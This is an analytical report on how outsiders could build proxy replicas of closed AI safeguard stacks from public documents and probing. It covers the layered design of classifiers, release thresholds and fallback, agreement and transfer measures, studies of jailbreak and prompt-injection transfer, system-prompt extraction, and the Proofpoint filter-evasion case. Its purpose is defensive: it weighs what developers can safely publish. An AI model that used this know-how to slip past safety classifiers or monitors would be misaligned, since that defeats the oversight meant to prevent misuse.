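# Proxy replicas of closed AI safeguards: what public information gives away, and what developers should publish

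## What a closed safeguard stack is, and what counts as a replica

A safeguard stack is the set of protections that an AI developer places around a model to prevent misuse. Developers build these stacks because their strongest language models can now give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, while most people who ask about computer security or biology have harmless reasons. Customers of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can use these models only through the company's own service, where every request and answer passes through the stack. The stack is closed, meaning that customers can send requests and read replies but cannot inspect the safeguards themselves. Developers describe some of the safeguards in research papers, help pages and system cards (the documents they publish about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards), and keep the rest private.

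A proxy replica is a stand-in that an outsider builds and fully controls to imitate a closed safeguard stack, called the target. Attackers could rehearse on a good replica without the developer noticing. Outside researchers, who rarely get to examine the target, could study a replica instead. Developers need to know how closely a replica can match the target when they decide how much to publish.

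### One request, layer by layer

A pharmacology student might innocently ask Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, how a snake venom lowers blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. But Anthropic counts toxicology as a dual-use field, meaning one that serves both good and harmful ends. Anthropic and OpenAI arrange their safeguard layers somewhat differently, but a typical request meets them in roughly the following order.

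The stack starts with the user's account, which can affect how strict the safeguards are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards of the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a more conservative boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different replies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a scheme that vets organizations and exempts those that pass from certain checks. Safeguards can also differ between products built on the same model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

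The next safeguard is the input classifier. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and decides whether to block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes one. The developer writes a classifier constitution, a set of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. A language model then generates example requests and answers for each category. The examples are then paraphrased and translated, and some are rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Another language model is trained on the results to score new inputs. On the Fable models, the checks cover files, web search results and memory as well as what the user typed (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*), so the student's attached lecture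 notes could trigger the classifier even if the question alone would not.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to another model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Fable 5's system passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic blocks some other requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

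A request that gets through reaches the model, which may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this layer is in the model's parameters, so there is no separate component to copy. Its strength varies a lot between models. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

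An output classifier checks the answer while the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues built one that updates its score at every token (a word or fragment of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If it passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, and the student would see a reply that breaks off.

Offline review happens after the conversation. Its monitoring programs can be more thorough because they do not have to keep pace with a live chat, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the live classifiers miss harmful content and how often they block harmless requests (false positives). The programs also find new jailbreaks, and the company then retrains the classifiers against them.

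### The release rule

The core of the live system fits in one line:

> Release the answer only if the input score is below the input threshold and the output score is below the output threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that both thresholds are 0.5. The student's question scores 0.2 and reaches the model. If the output score rises to 0.6 halfway through the reply, the system stops the reply there, and a later drop in the score can't restart it. The rule uses "only if" because the model can still refuse when both scores are low. Account checks shift the thresholds. For example, exempting a vetted laboratory amounts to setting a threshold that no score can reach.

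Anyone imitating the rule has to get the scores about right and put the thresholds in the right place, and the thresholds are a policy choice that changes. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. A perfect replica of the July biology classifier would have been badly out of date by mid-August.

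Newer designs also depart from the two-score rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that prompted it, because a disguised answer can look harmless when read alone. To save computing, a lightweight screen checks all traffic and passes only what it flags to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the decision. This cascade stops an answer only if both stages flag it, whereas under the 2025 rule either score could stop it.

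In the final version, the screen is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The more compute-intensive stage combines the probe with an external classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent to compute, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt this design. The design is also harder to replicate, because outsiders have no access to a closed model's internal numbers and can only fit a probe to some other model.

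Seen from outside, all of these designs return a yes or a no. *SoK*, a survey of such systems (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines a guardrail broadly enough to cover any of them, as something that takes the prompt, the response or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". The two-score rule is a simple case of this definition, and it is close enough to these designs to reason with.

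### Three ways to build a stand-in

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, has an entry for proxy models. Attackers use them to "simulate complete access to the target model" offline. The entry lists three ways to get one.

An outsider can train a proxy using data sets, model designs and pre-trained models that resemble the target's. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a proxy of their own detector of malicious network traffic from a public paper, matched its performance and then found inputs that evaded detection. As insiders, however, they knew what the real training data looked like.

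The second way is to send the target many requests, record its responses and train a separate model to imitate them. A Berkeley group did this with commercial translation services in 2020 and found that errors they provoked in the copy also appeared in the real services. This carrying over of weaknesses from replica to target is called transfer. A safeguard gives an outsider less to train on per query, because it returns little more than a yes or a no, while a translation service returns a whole sentence.

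Or the outsider can use an off-the-shelf model as it is. MITRE rates this route only "Feasible", compared with "Demonstrated" for both routes that involve training.

These definitions concern single models, but a stack has several parts. For a stack, a proxy replica is anything an outsider fully controls that takes a request and returns the decision the target would: answer, refuse or fall back. Its internals need not resemble the target's. Its quality depends on agreement, the share of inputs on which replica and target make the same decision. A replica may also cover a single layer, such as one classifier, but that does not replicate the whole stack.

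The definition excludes stolen weights, which are the parameters of a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifiers, so they don't need a replica of the safeguards. Anthropic has separate standards for deployment safeguards and for the security of the weights.

Copying a whole model's abilities is usually a much larger project than replicating a safeguard. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes it as training a clone on the answers to systematic queries. The clone has to write good answers, whereas a safeguard replica only has to predict whether the target would give one. MITRE records that in 2019 researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before its full release, using OpenAI's published description and open-source materials. Their work shows what public documents could give away, although they copied an ability and not a safeguard.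 The two projects overlap somewhat, because a clone trained on a model's refusals as well as its answers will learn to refuse some of the same requests. RAND also points out that attackers can use clones as "training ranges".

Finally, this report excludes replicas built from insider leaks. An employee who hands over the real constitution or thresholds supplies pieces of the target itself. A replica built from them might be excellent, but it would not show how much public information gives away.

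### What "public information alone" can mean

People who say that they built a replica from public information alone may mean any of three things.

In the strictest sense, they used only documents: papers, system cards, usage policies and help pages. They never interacted with the target, and the developer has no record of them except perhaps a visit to its website.

More loosely, they used documents plus what any customer notices in ordinary use. When the student's venom question produces a notice that the conversation has moved to Opus 5, the student learns which side of the boundary that question fell on. Such observations come haphazardly, from whatever the person happened to be working on.

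The loosest sense also includes systematic probing, sending requests to a system to learn its rules from its responses. The prober uses the same interface as the student but picks each request for what the reply will reveal, and may send thousands. MITRE likewise distinguishes active scanning of a system from reconnaissance that involves no contact with it. Unlike reading, probing produces requests that the developer can act on. MITRE recommends limiting the number and rate of queries, but acknowledges that this may not help against attacks that need few requests or that run on an offline model. Anthropic charges for some refused requests that would otherwise be free, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

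Each sense calls for a different remedy. If a replica works only after heavy probing, withholding documents would have done little to prevent it, and the developer should look to query limits and account checks. If it works from documents alone, the developer cannot stop it once the documents are public.

### Two borderline cases

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as Fable 5's full system prompt within about a day of the model's release. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* reports that he did the same within hours of Fable 5.1's release in September.

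People usually get "leaked" system prompts by inducing the model to recite its instructions, not from an insider. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* gives this explanation for a similar file. The text is therefore a product of probing, even though everyone who downloads it afterwards only reads a document. The three senses of "public" stay distinct only if we label each piece of information by the step that first obtained it. Some of the same text may also be public in the strictest sense, because Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its chat products, as the programmer Simon Willison has described. Analytics Vidhya calls the official text a short core and the extracted one the whole product prompt.

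Either way, the prompt alone is not a replica, because text cannot take requests or return decisions. Loading it into an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, would create a system that does both and so counts as a replica. It would probably be a poor one, because its refusal training would come from a different model and it would lack the classifiers, which work outside the prompt.

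The research classifiers of Sharma and colleagues make decisions, but they are not an outsider's replica because Anthropic built and runs them. An outsider who followed the paper to train classifiers on an open-weight model would have a replica of the gathered-artifacts kind. The paper includes the training objective, the full constitutions and the prompt templates, though the researchers say they left out certain details to keep the system secure.

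Such an outsider would be copying the prototype, however, and the target has since changed. The paper's improved classifiers dealt with chemical weapons, while those Anthropic deployed in May 2025 covered only biological weapons at first, and the 2026 design has a different structure. A rebuild would also lack the original's accidental faults. During red-teaming (testing by people who try to break a system), Sharma and colleagues found a fault in the surrounding software that had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier fired, which nobody could have inferred from the design.

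### The argument for withholding details

The case for secrecy, so far as it rests on replicas, runs as follows.

1. Public sources settle enough of the stack for an outsider to build a stand-in.
2. The stand-in decides as the target does.
3. Weaknesses found on the stand-in transfer to the target.
4. Publication tells attackers something that they would not have learned anyway.
5. The harm from this exceeds the benefit of publishing.

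Therefore developers should withhold the details of their safeguards.

MITRE already gives advice close to this conclusion. Its mitigations include limiting the public release of technical information about an organization's AI stack, and of data, algorithms and model designs that the organization uses in production or that are representative of those it uses. MITRE presents this as general good practice and does not weigh it against the benefits of publishing.

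The premises need different kinds of evidence. Agreement between a replica and its target does not guarantee transfer. Most everyday requests are harmless and easy to classify, so a replica could match the target on nearly all of them and still share none of its blind spots. The premise about what attackers would have learned anyway is fairly tested against an attacker who uses the service, reads its refusals and trades findings with others, rather than one who starts from nothing. Premise 5 needs an account of what publication is good for. Anthropic gives one reason in its 2025 report, which it published to contribute to a wider discussion, in industry and society, of how to develop AI safely.

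Even if the premises about replicas were false, some secrecy could still be right, because a published detail can help an attacker directly. Anthropic declined to say which weapons scenarios it had prioritized, to avoid making misuse attempts more likely, and that reason doesn't depend on replicas. The premises can also hold for some safeguard details and not others. For example, it could be harmless to publish that a stack contains an output classifier but reckless to publish the exact threshold at which the classifier fires.

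## How close a replica is, and whether its weaknesses carry over

Premise 2 of the argument for secrecy is that a replica makes the same decisions as the target, and premise 3 is that weaknesses found in the replica also exist in the target. *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of security techniques, links the two premises by stating that an attack should carry over if the proxies are "close enough" to the target, but it gives no measure of closeness. Several measures exist, and the most obvious ones can give a poor replica an excellent score.

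### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals someone might have in copying a classifier.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. For a safety classifier, the correct answer depends on whether a request is actually dangerous, not on what the target decided.

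Agreement, also called fidelity, measures how closely the copy matches the target on a chosen set of inputs, whether the target is right or wrong. An agreement figure therefore means little until we know what those inputs were.

A copy is functionally equivalent to its target if it gives the same answer on every possible input. The two may still differ internally, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function, and no amount of querying can tell them apart.

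Accuracy and agreement conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, and a safeguard with a safety margin flags some harmless requests by design. If Anthropic's classifier flags the pharmacology student's harmless venom question, a faithful replica has to flag it too, while a more accurate one would let it through and so agree less with the classifier.

A replica of a closed safeguard stack cannot practically be made functionally equivalent to the original. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the parameters of small two-layer networks, but they needed the networks' raw numerical outputs at high precision, which a safeguard does not return. They also proved that some networks respond to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the number of queries needed to find the response grows exponentially with the network's width. Even someone who has the parameters of two networks has no fast general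 way to check that they are equivalent. The practical measure is therefore agreement on selected inputs. This requires the target's decisions, so someone working only from documents can build a replica but cannot determine how good it is.

### Why accuracy does not fix agreement

Suppose that the target is right on 92 percent of a set of requests and the replica on 90 percent. If the only possible answers are "allow" and "block", they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. This gives a simple formula:

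> Agreement = 100% − target's error rate − replica's error rate + 2 × share of inputs that both get wrong

If the target errs on 8 percent of requests and the replica on 10 percent, their agreement is 82 percent plus twice the percentage of requests that both get wrong. Agreement is therefore 82 percent if they never err on the same request, and 98 percent if the replica errs on every request that the target gets wrong. Both limits follow from general results. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that the share of inputs both models get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus one. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves that agreement cannot exceed one minus the gap between the accuracies.

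Agreement between a real copy and its target can fall well inside the limits set by their accuracies. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, a copy trained on only 250 of the target's answers classified 88.0 percent of small photographs correctly, compared with 95.8 percent for the target. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from about 84 to 92 percent of the photographs, and the measured agreement was 88.8 percent.

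A replica and its target agree on some requests by coincidence. If the target is right on 92 percent of requests, the replica is right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent, both will be right on 82.8 percent and both wrong on 0.8 percent. They will therefore agree on 83.6 percent of requests even if the replica has captured nothing particular to the target. Coincidental agreement grows with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95 percent of the time and agree 90.5 percent of the time.

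Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

> Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In our example, 98 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.88 and 82 percent gives about −0.10. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied the formula to right and wrong answers to test whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when neither party makes any errors, and that it cannot be high when their accuracies differ a lot, even if their errors overlap as much as possible.

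### When blocks are rare

Safeguards block a small share of ordinary traffic, which makes raw agreement almost useless as a measure of a replica. Suppose that the target receives 10,000 requests and blocks 100. Consider three replicas:

- A silent replica never blocks anything.
- A patchy replica blocks 60 of the target's 100 and 40 other requests.
- A strict replica blocks all of the target's 100 and 200 other requests.

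| Replica | Target's blocks missed | Extra blocks | Agreement on all traffic | Kappa (allow or block) | Agreement on a half-blocked test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Patchy | 40 of 100 | 40 | 99.2% | 0.60 | 79.8% |
| Strict | 0 of 100 | 200 | 98.0% | 0.49 | 99.0% |

The silent replica agrees with the target on 99 percent of requests although it contains no safeguard. The patchy replica agrees on 99.2 percent but misses 40 percent of the requests that the target blocks. The silent replica scores poorly on kappa, but the patchy one still scores higher than the strict one. The last column shows the results when the tester instead draws half of the inputs from requests that the target blocks and half from requests that it allows. The strict replica then scores far higher than the others.

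The best replica depends on its purpose. The target lets through everything the strict replica lets through, so the strict replica would suit someone who wants to predict what will pass. But a researcher who used it to estimate how many requests the target blocks would get three times the true number. The patchy replica would give that researcher exactly the right total, although many of the requests it blocks are ones the target lets through.

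A claim that a replica "matches the target 99 percent of the time" is therefore not, by itself, evidence for premise 2. At a minimum, a reader needs to know what share of the target's blocks the replica reproduces, how many requests it blocks that the target allows, and where the test requests came from.

### Shared decisions and shared errors

A safeguard's most important weakness is letting harmful requests through. A weakness found on a replica transfers only if the target makes the same mistake, so the useful figure is the share of the replica's mistakes that the target also makes.

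In the example with accuracies of 92 and 90 percent, this share depends heavily on the agreement rate. At 98 percent agreement, the target makes 80 percent of the replica's mistakes. At 83.6 percent, the level expected by chance, it makes 8 percent of them, which is its ordinary error rate, and at 82 percent it makes none.

Errors are harder to count when a stack can also fall back to a weaker model, because it can then be wrong in more than one way. To handle this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

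A replica can have a kappa near 1 and still share none of the target's weaknesses, because the target's dangerous mistakes are too few to lower kappa much. Suppose that 20 of the 9,900 requests the target allowed were harmful ones it should have blocked. A replica that blocks those 20 and matches the target on every other request would agree with it on 99.8 percent of requests, with a kappa of 0.91.

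Copies also tend to diverge on unusual inputs, which attackers look for. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier on identical labelled data, varying only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4 percent of ordinary test images but on only 67.1 percent of images altered to mislead the original classifier. When the researchers also fixed the random choices, leaving only tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, the figures rose to 93.7 and 73.6 percent. An outsider imitating a closed safeguard starts with far less than the target's own training data.

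Transfer does not strictly require high agreement either. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reported that inputs crafted using replicas of limited accuracy could still mislead the original classifiers. Premise 3 can therefore be true of a replica even when premise 2 is false, so a developer cannot dismiss a crude replica just because its decisions often differ from the original's.

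### What raises or lowers transfer

The theory of transfer comes from work on small classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that weaknesses carried over between different types of handwritten-digit classifier, but very unevenly, at rates from 0.82 to 91.43 percent. It also found that an attacker could use stand-ins to mislead commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

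Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained much of the unevenness. Suppose that an attacker changes an input slightly, in whichever direction increases the replica's error fastest. The effect on the target is roughly:

> Increase in target's error ≈ size of the change × target's sensitivity × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the direction that damages the replica most and the direction that damages the target most. At 0 degrees, the attack does as much damage as one designed with full knowledge of the target. At 60 degrees it does half as much, and at 90 degrees it does none.

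The target's sensitivity limits how well attacks can transfer, so a developer who makes the target more robust reduces transfer from every replica. Demontis and colleagues add that the replica's stability also matters. If retraining the replica on fresh data of the same kind would shift its weak points, those weak points are probably accidents of one training run and are unlikely to exist in the target. Simpler replicas tend to be more stable, so a more complex replica is not always more useful. The formula assumes that inputs can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can but words can't, so for language models it is only a guide to the relevant factors.

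*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case of two networks that give the same output for every input but differ inside. It proves that any attack that changes only the input works equally well on both. Attacks that change a network's internal numbers carry over only if the two networks arrange those numbers in similar ways. If one network's internal numbers are a random rotation of the other's, the share of the damage that carries over is typically about one divided by the square root of how many numbers there are, which is under 2 percent for 4,096 numbers.

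The result may still offer developers some comfort, even though customers of a closed service can't change its internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues argue that images work rather like internal changes in many models that combine vision with language, because a separate component converts the image before the language model processes it. Recent evidence on safety classifiers fits this argument. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), images altered to make one of four open safety classifiers raise a false alarm succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 percent of the time on that classifier and 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time on the others, which process images differently. However, the researchers were studying false alarms and preferred attacks that did not transfer, so their figures do not show how well an attacker who wanted transfer would do.

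### Transfer between language models

Separately developed language models share some of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This was true of every pair on the larger leaderboard and 97.5 percent of pairs on the smaller. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A replica built on a strong open-weight model might therefore share some of a target's mistakes even without copying it. However, these were errors on ordinary test questions, and the pattern may be different for safety decisions.

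*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports tests of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models without separate classifiers. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Training one model to imitate another increased transfer between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. An outsider cannot calculate this similarity for a closed model, because it depends on internal representations that only the developer can see.

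Attacks developed on one model have repeatedly failed to transfer to stronger models. The clearest recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5, although attacks developed with feedback from GPT-5 worked about 5 percent of the time. The small models had only about four billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger stand-ins.

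Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model it first worked on. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, though, and the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. Attacks also failed fairly often when rerun on the model they had already beaten, so even a perfect replica would not give an attacker a transfer rate of 100 percent.

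This asymmetry works against most attackers who use replicas, because an outsider's replica will usually be weaker than its target, and attacks fail to transfer from weak models to strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues relied on this when they decided what to release. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model and kept the rest for AI developers and government institutes.

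These prompt injection experiments tested whether a model obeys the wrong person, and none involved a full stack of misuse safeguards. *STACK* (2025), by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues from the safety research organization FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes attacks on a research pipeline of such safeguards built from open models. Attacks developed on a stand-in for the pipeline succeeded against it 33 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for attacks developed with direct feedback from the pipeline.

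The 33 percent figure does not measure the risk to a deployed system. The researchers chose their best candidates by checking them against the target's individual components, which an outsider could not do with a closed stack. Their output classifier read only finished answers, and they expect the transferred attack to fail against classifiers that, like Anthropic's, read an answer as the model writes it. The pipeline also had no account checks or offline review. However, the researchers made the attack harder by setting the classifiers to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most products.

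McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make their safeguard models meaningfully different from anything an attacker could use as a stand-in, for example by training them on private data. They also advise against releasing models closely related to the safeguard models.

On this evidence, premise 3 is a poor default assumption when the target is strong and an outsider's replica is weaker. It is more plausible when the replica shares the target's ancestry. Low transfer rates are less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can easily produce many candidates offline. At a transfer rate of 2 percent, 100 candidates would yield two successes on average. The attacker would still have to try the candidates on the target to find out which work, and the developer can monitor those attempts.

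### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security copied part of a commercial email filter and used what they learned to get better scores from the original. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case, classes it as an exercise, so the purpose was to test the filter rather than defraud anyone.

The filter was part of Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that scores incoming messages and blocks spam. The product wrote some of its scores into each message's headers, lines of technical information that most readers never see. Customers used these scores to see how the filter had judged their mail. If a message went to an address that did not exist, some customers' mail servers bounced it back with the headers attached, so the sender could read the scores.

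The scores gave outsiders much more information than an AI model's refusals do. A score shows how far a message was from the boundary, so the sender can learn something by comparing the scores of two messages that both got through.

The researchers used the scores to build a copy of the scoring model. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), they used insights from the copy to write malicious emails that scored well on the live system and went undetected. They presented the work at the security conference DerbyCon and released their code under the name Proof Pudding.

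The case then entered the public CVE register of software flaws. NIST, the American standards agency, published *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* on March 30, 2020. The entry covers versions of Email Protection up to September 8, 2019. It classifies the problem as "Incorrect Comparison", a label that fits poorly because the flaw was that the filter revealed its scores. It describes the attacker's goal as delivering malicious emails but does not estimate how many would get through.

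Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the researchers had copied one part of a larger system. The copied engine, called MLX, was used only to detect spam, not to block viruses or other malware. The researchers had modelled an interim score that the product did not use directly to block anything. Most customers also ran another engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so Proofpoint considered it immune to this kind of copying. Proofpoint also said it changed its spam rules every five minutes. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity.

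Proofpoint had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound minor, but it acknowledged in its reply that every version of Email Protection was affected. It also said that the "vast majority" of customers had the additional engine, which means some relied on MLX alone. For them, a copy of MLX was much closer to a copy of the whole spam filter.

Even so, the reply is right that a copy should be tested against the whole system's decision, which determines whether an email reaches an inbox. The copy replicated one layer, and its makers showed transfer to that layer's score. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint published a measurement of agreement or transfer for the whole system. Similarly, a good copy of one of Anthropic's classifiers would not by itself be a good copy of the stack around Fable 5.

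Proofpoint mainly advised customers to stop the bounces by setting the product to reject mail for nonexistent addresses. It also told them they could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective. Customers who did so would no longer see how the filter had scored their mail.

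## What system cards, safeguard reports and usage policies reveal

Premise 1 of the argument for secrecy is that public sources settle enough of a safeguard stack for an outsider to build a stand-in. The strictest test of it uses documents alone, with no requests to the target. The documents that developers publish contain four kinds of fact:

- Scope is the set of topics that the safeguards cover.
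- Structure is which layers exist and how they pass requests to one another.
- Performance is how often the layers block harmful and harmless requests, usually on a particular test.
- Implementation is whatever produces the individual decisions: the classifier constitution, the training examples, the thresholds and the parameters.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a great deal about the scope and structure of their safeguards, a fair number of performance figures, and little about the implementation of their deployed systems. Structure determines the form of the release rule, and scope indicates roughly what its scores measure. Only the implementation determines what score a request gets and whether that score is high enough to block it. Performance figures narrow the range of possible implementations but don't identify the one in use.

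### Topics and layers

Customers need to know which work a safeguard will interrupt, so developers publish lists of covered topics. Anthropic's help page for the Fable models lists three fields in which requests may fall back to a less capable model. The first is offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware. The second is biology, where the classifiers catch "a large fraction" of dual-use requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and drug design. The third is a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips. According to the page, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the others.

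The topics that trigger a fallback to another model differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, biology questions do not trigger a fallback from Opus 5, because the company considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its dual-use biology requests fall back to Opus 5. A reader could work out which topics each model's safeguards cover without sending any requests.

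Developers also describe the threat that the list is meant to address. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions, over weeks or months, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The company concentrates on preventing such sustained help and acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help. In the companion report on activating these protections, Anthropic says the measures are not meant to withhold single, commonly available facts, although they often do. They therefore block more than Anthropic intends, and a reader cannot tell how much more.

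Companies withhold the most specific details of what their safeguards cover when they think those details could inspire an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three catastrophic cyberattacks that the safeguards must prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also developed three biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, but does not publish them. Readers therefore learn more about what the cyber safeguards must catch than about what the biological ones must.

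The companies describe the structure of their safeguards almost as freely. Besides the live classifiers, offline review and exemptions for vetted users, Anthropic's safeguards report describes a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, outside firms that watch forums and black markets for them, and a plan for fixing the classifiers when one turns up. Someone building a replica mainly has to imitate the live classifiers and the model's own refusals, but the rest of the program also matters because it keeps changing the safeguards they are trying to copy.

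OpenAI describes the order in which Astra's live checks run. Fast classifiers first decide whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any flags it, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For some uses, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check decides whether it is harmful.

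OpenAI describes the safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that it has released with open weights. This detail is unusually helpful to imitators because they can download a model similar to the closed component, although OpenAI does not publish the full policies that the component enforces.

### What the numbers give away

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on several sets of biology questions. A question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer. They blocked 64.6 percent of WMDP, a public benchmark that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, 72.3 percent of a virology test, and all the requests from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning. Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to block everything in the outside benchmarks, because those benchmarks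 exclude the most dangerous material.

If a developer publishes the share of a public benchmark's questions that its safeguard blocks, an outsider can adjust a replica's threshold until it blocks the same share. The replica may still block different questions, though. If replica and target each block 64.6 percent of the questions, their decisions could match on all of them or on as few as 29.2 percent. If their decisions were independent, they would match on 54.3 percent.

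The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports a test that comes closer to measuring how much a written standard would help someone build a replica. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compiled a set of biology requests and marked which ones a model should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of those and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. A replica that followed SecureBio's labels perfectly would therefore disagree with Astra on 17.1 percent of the requests marked for refusal and 4.7 percent of the harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the two would agree 89.1 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements may arise because SecureBio and OpenAI differ on what to refuse, rather than because the safeguards made mistakes, but a replica would have to reproduce them either way.

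Performance figures can occasionally reveal a lot about how safeguards treat one kind of request. OpenAI offers vetted defenders more permissive access, called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 92 percent with Daybreak Blue and 2.4 percent without it. Since the model can clearly do the work, a reader can conclude that the standard safeguards stop nearly all of it. OpenAI had good reason to publish the comparison, because defenders need to know what they would gain by applying.

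Billing information can also reveal how well classifiers perform. When a Fable request is blocked before any answer begins, Anthropic charges for it only if it falls into one of the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which are biology, frontier language model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so a customer reading about billing in September 2026 could infer that the cyber classifiers were blocking harmless requests more often than the classifiers for those three categories.

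### A published recipe with many possible results

Developers generally say little about implementation. The main exception is the Constitutional Classifiers paper of January 2025, in which Sharma and colleagues explain how to use written rules and machine-written examples to build a working classifier, in enough detail for others to try it.

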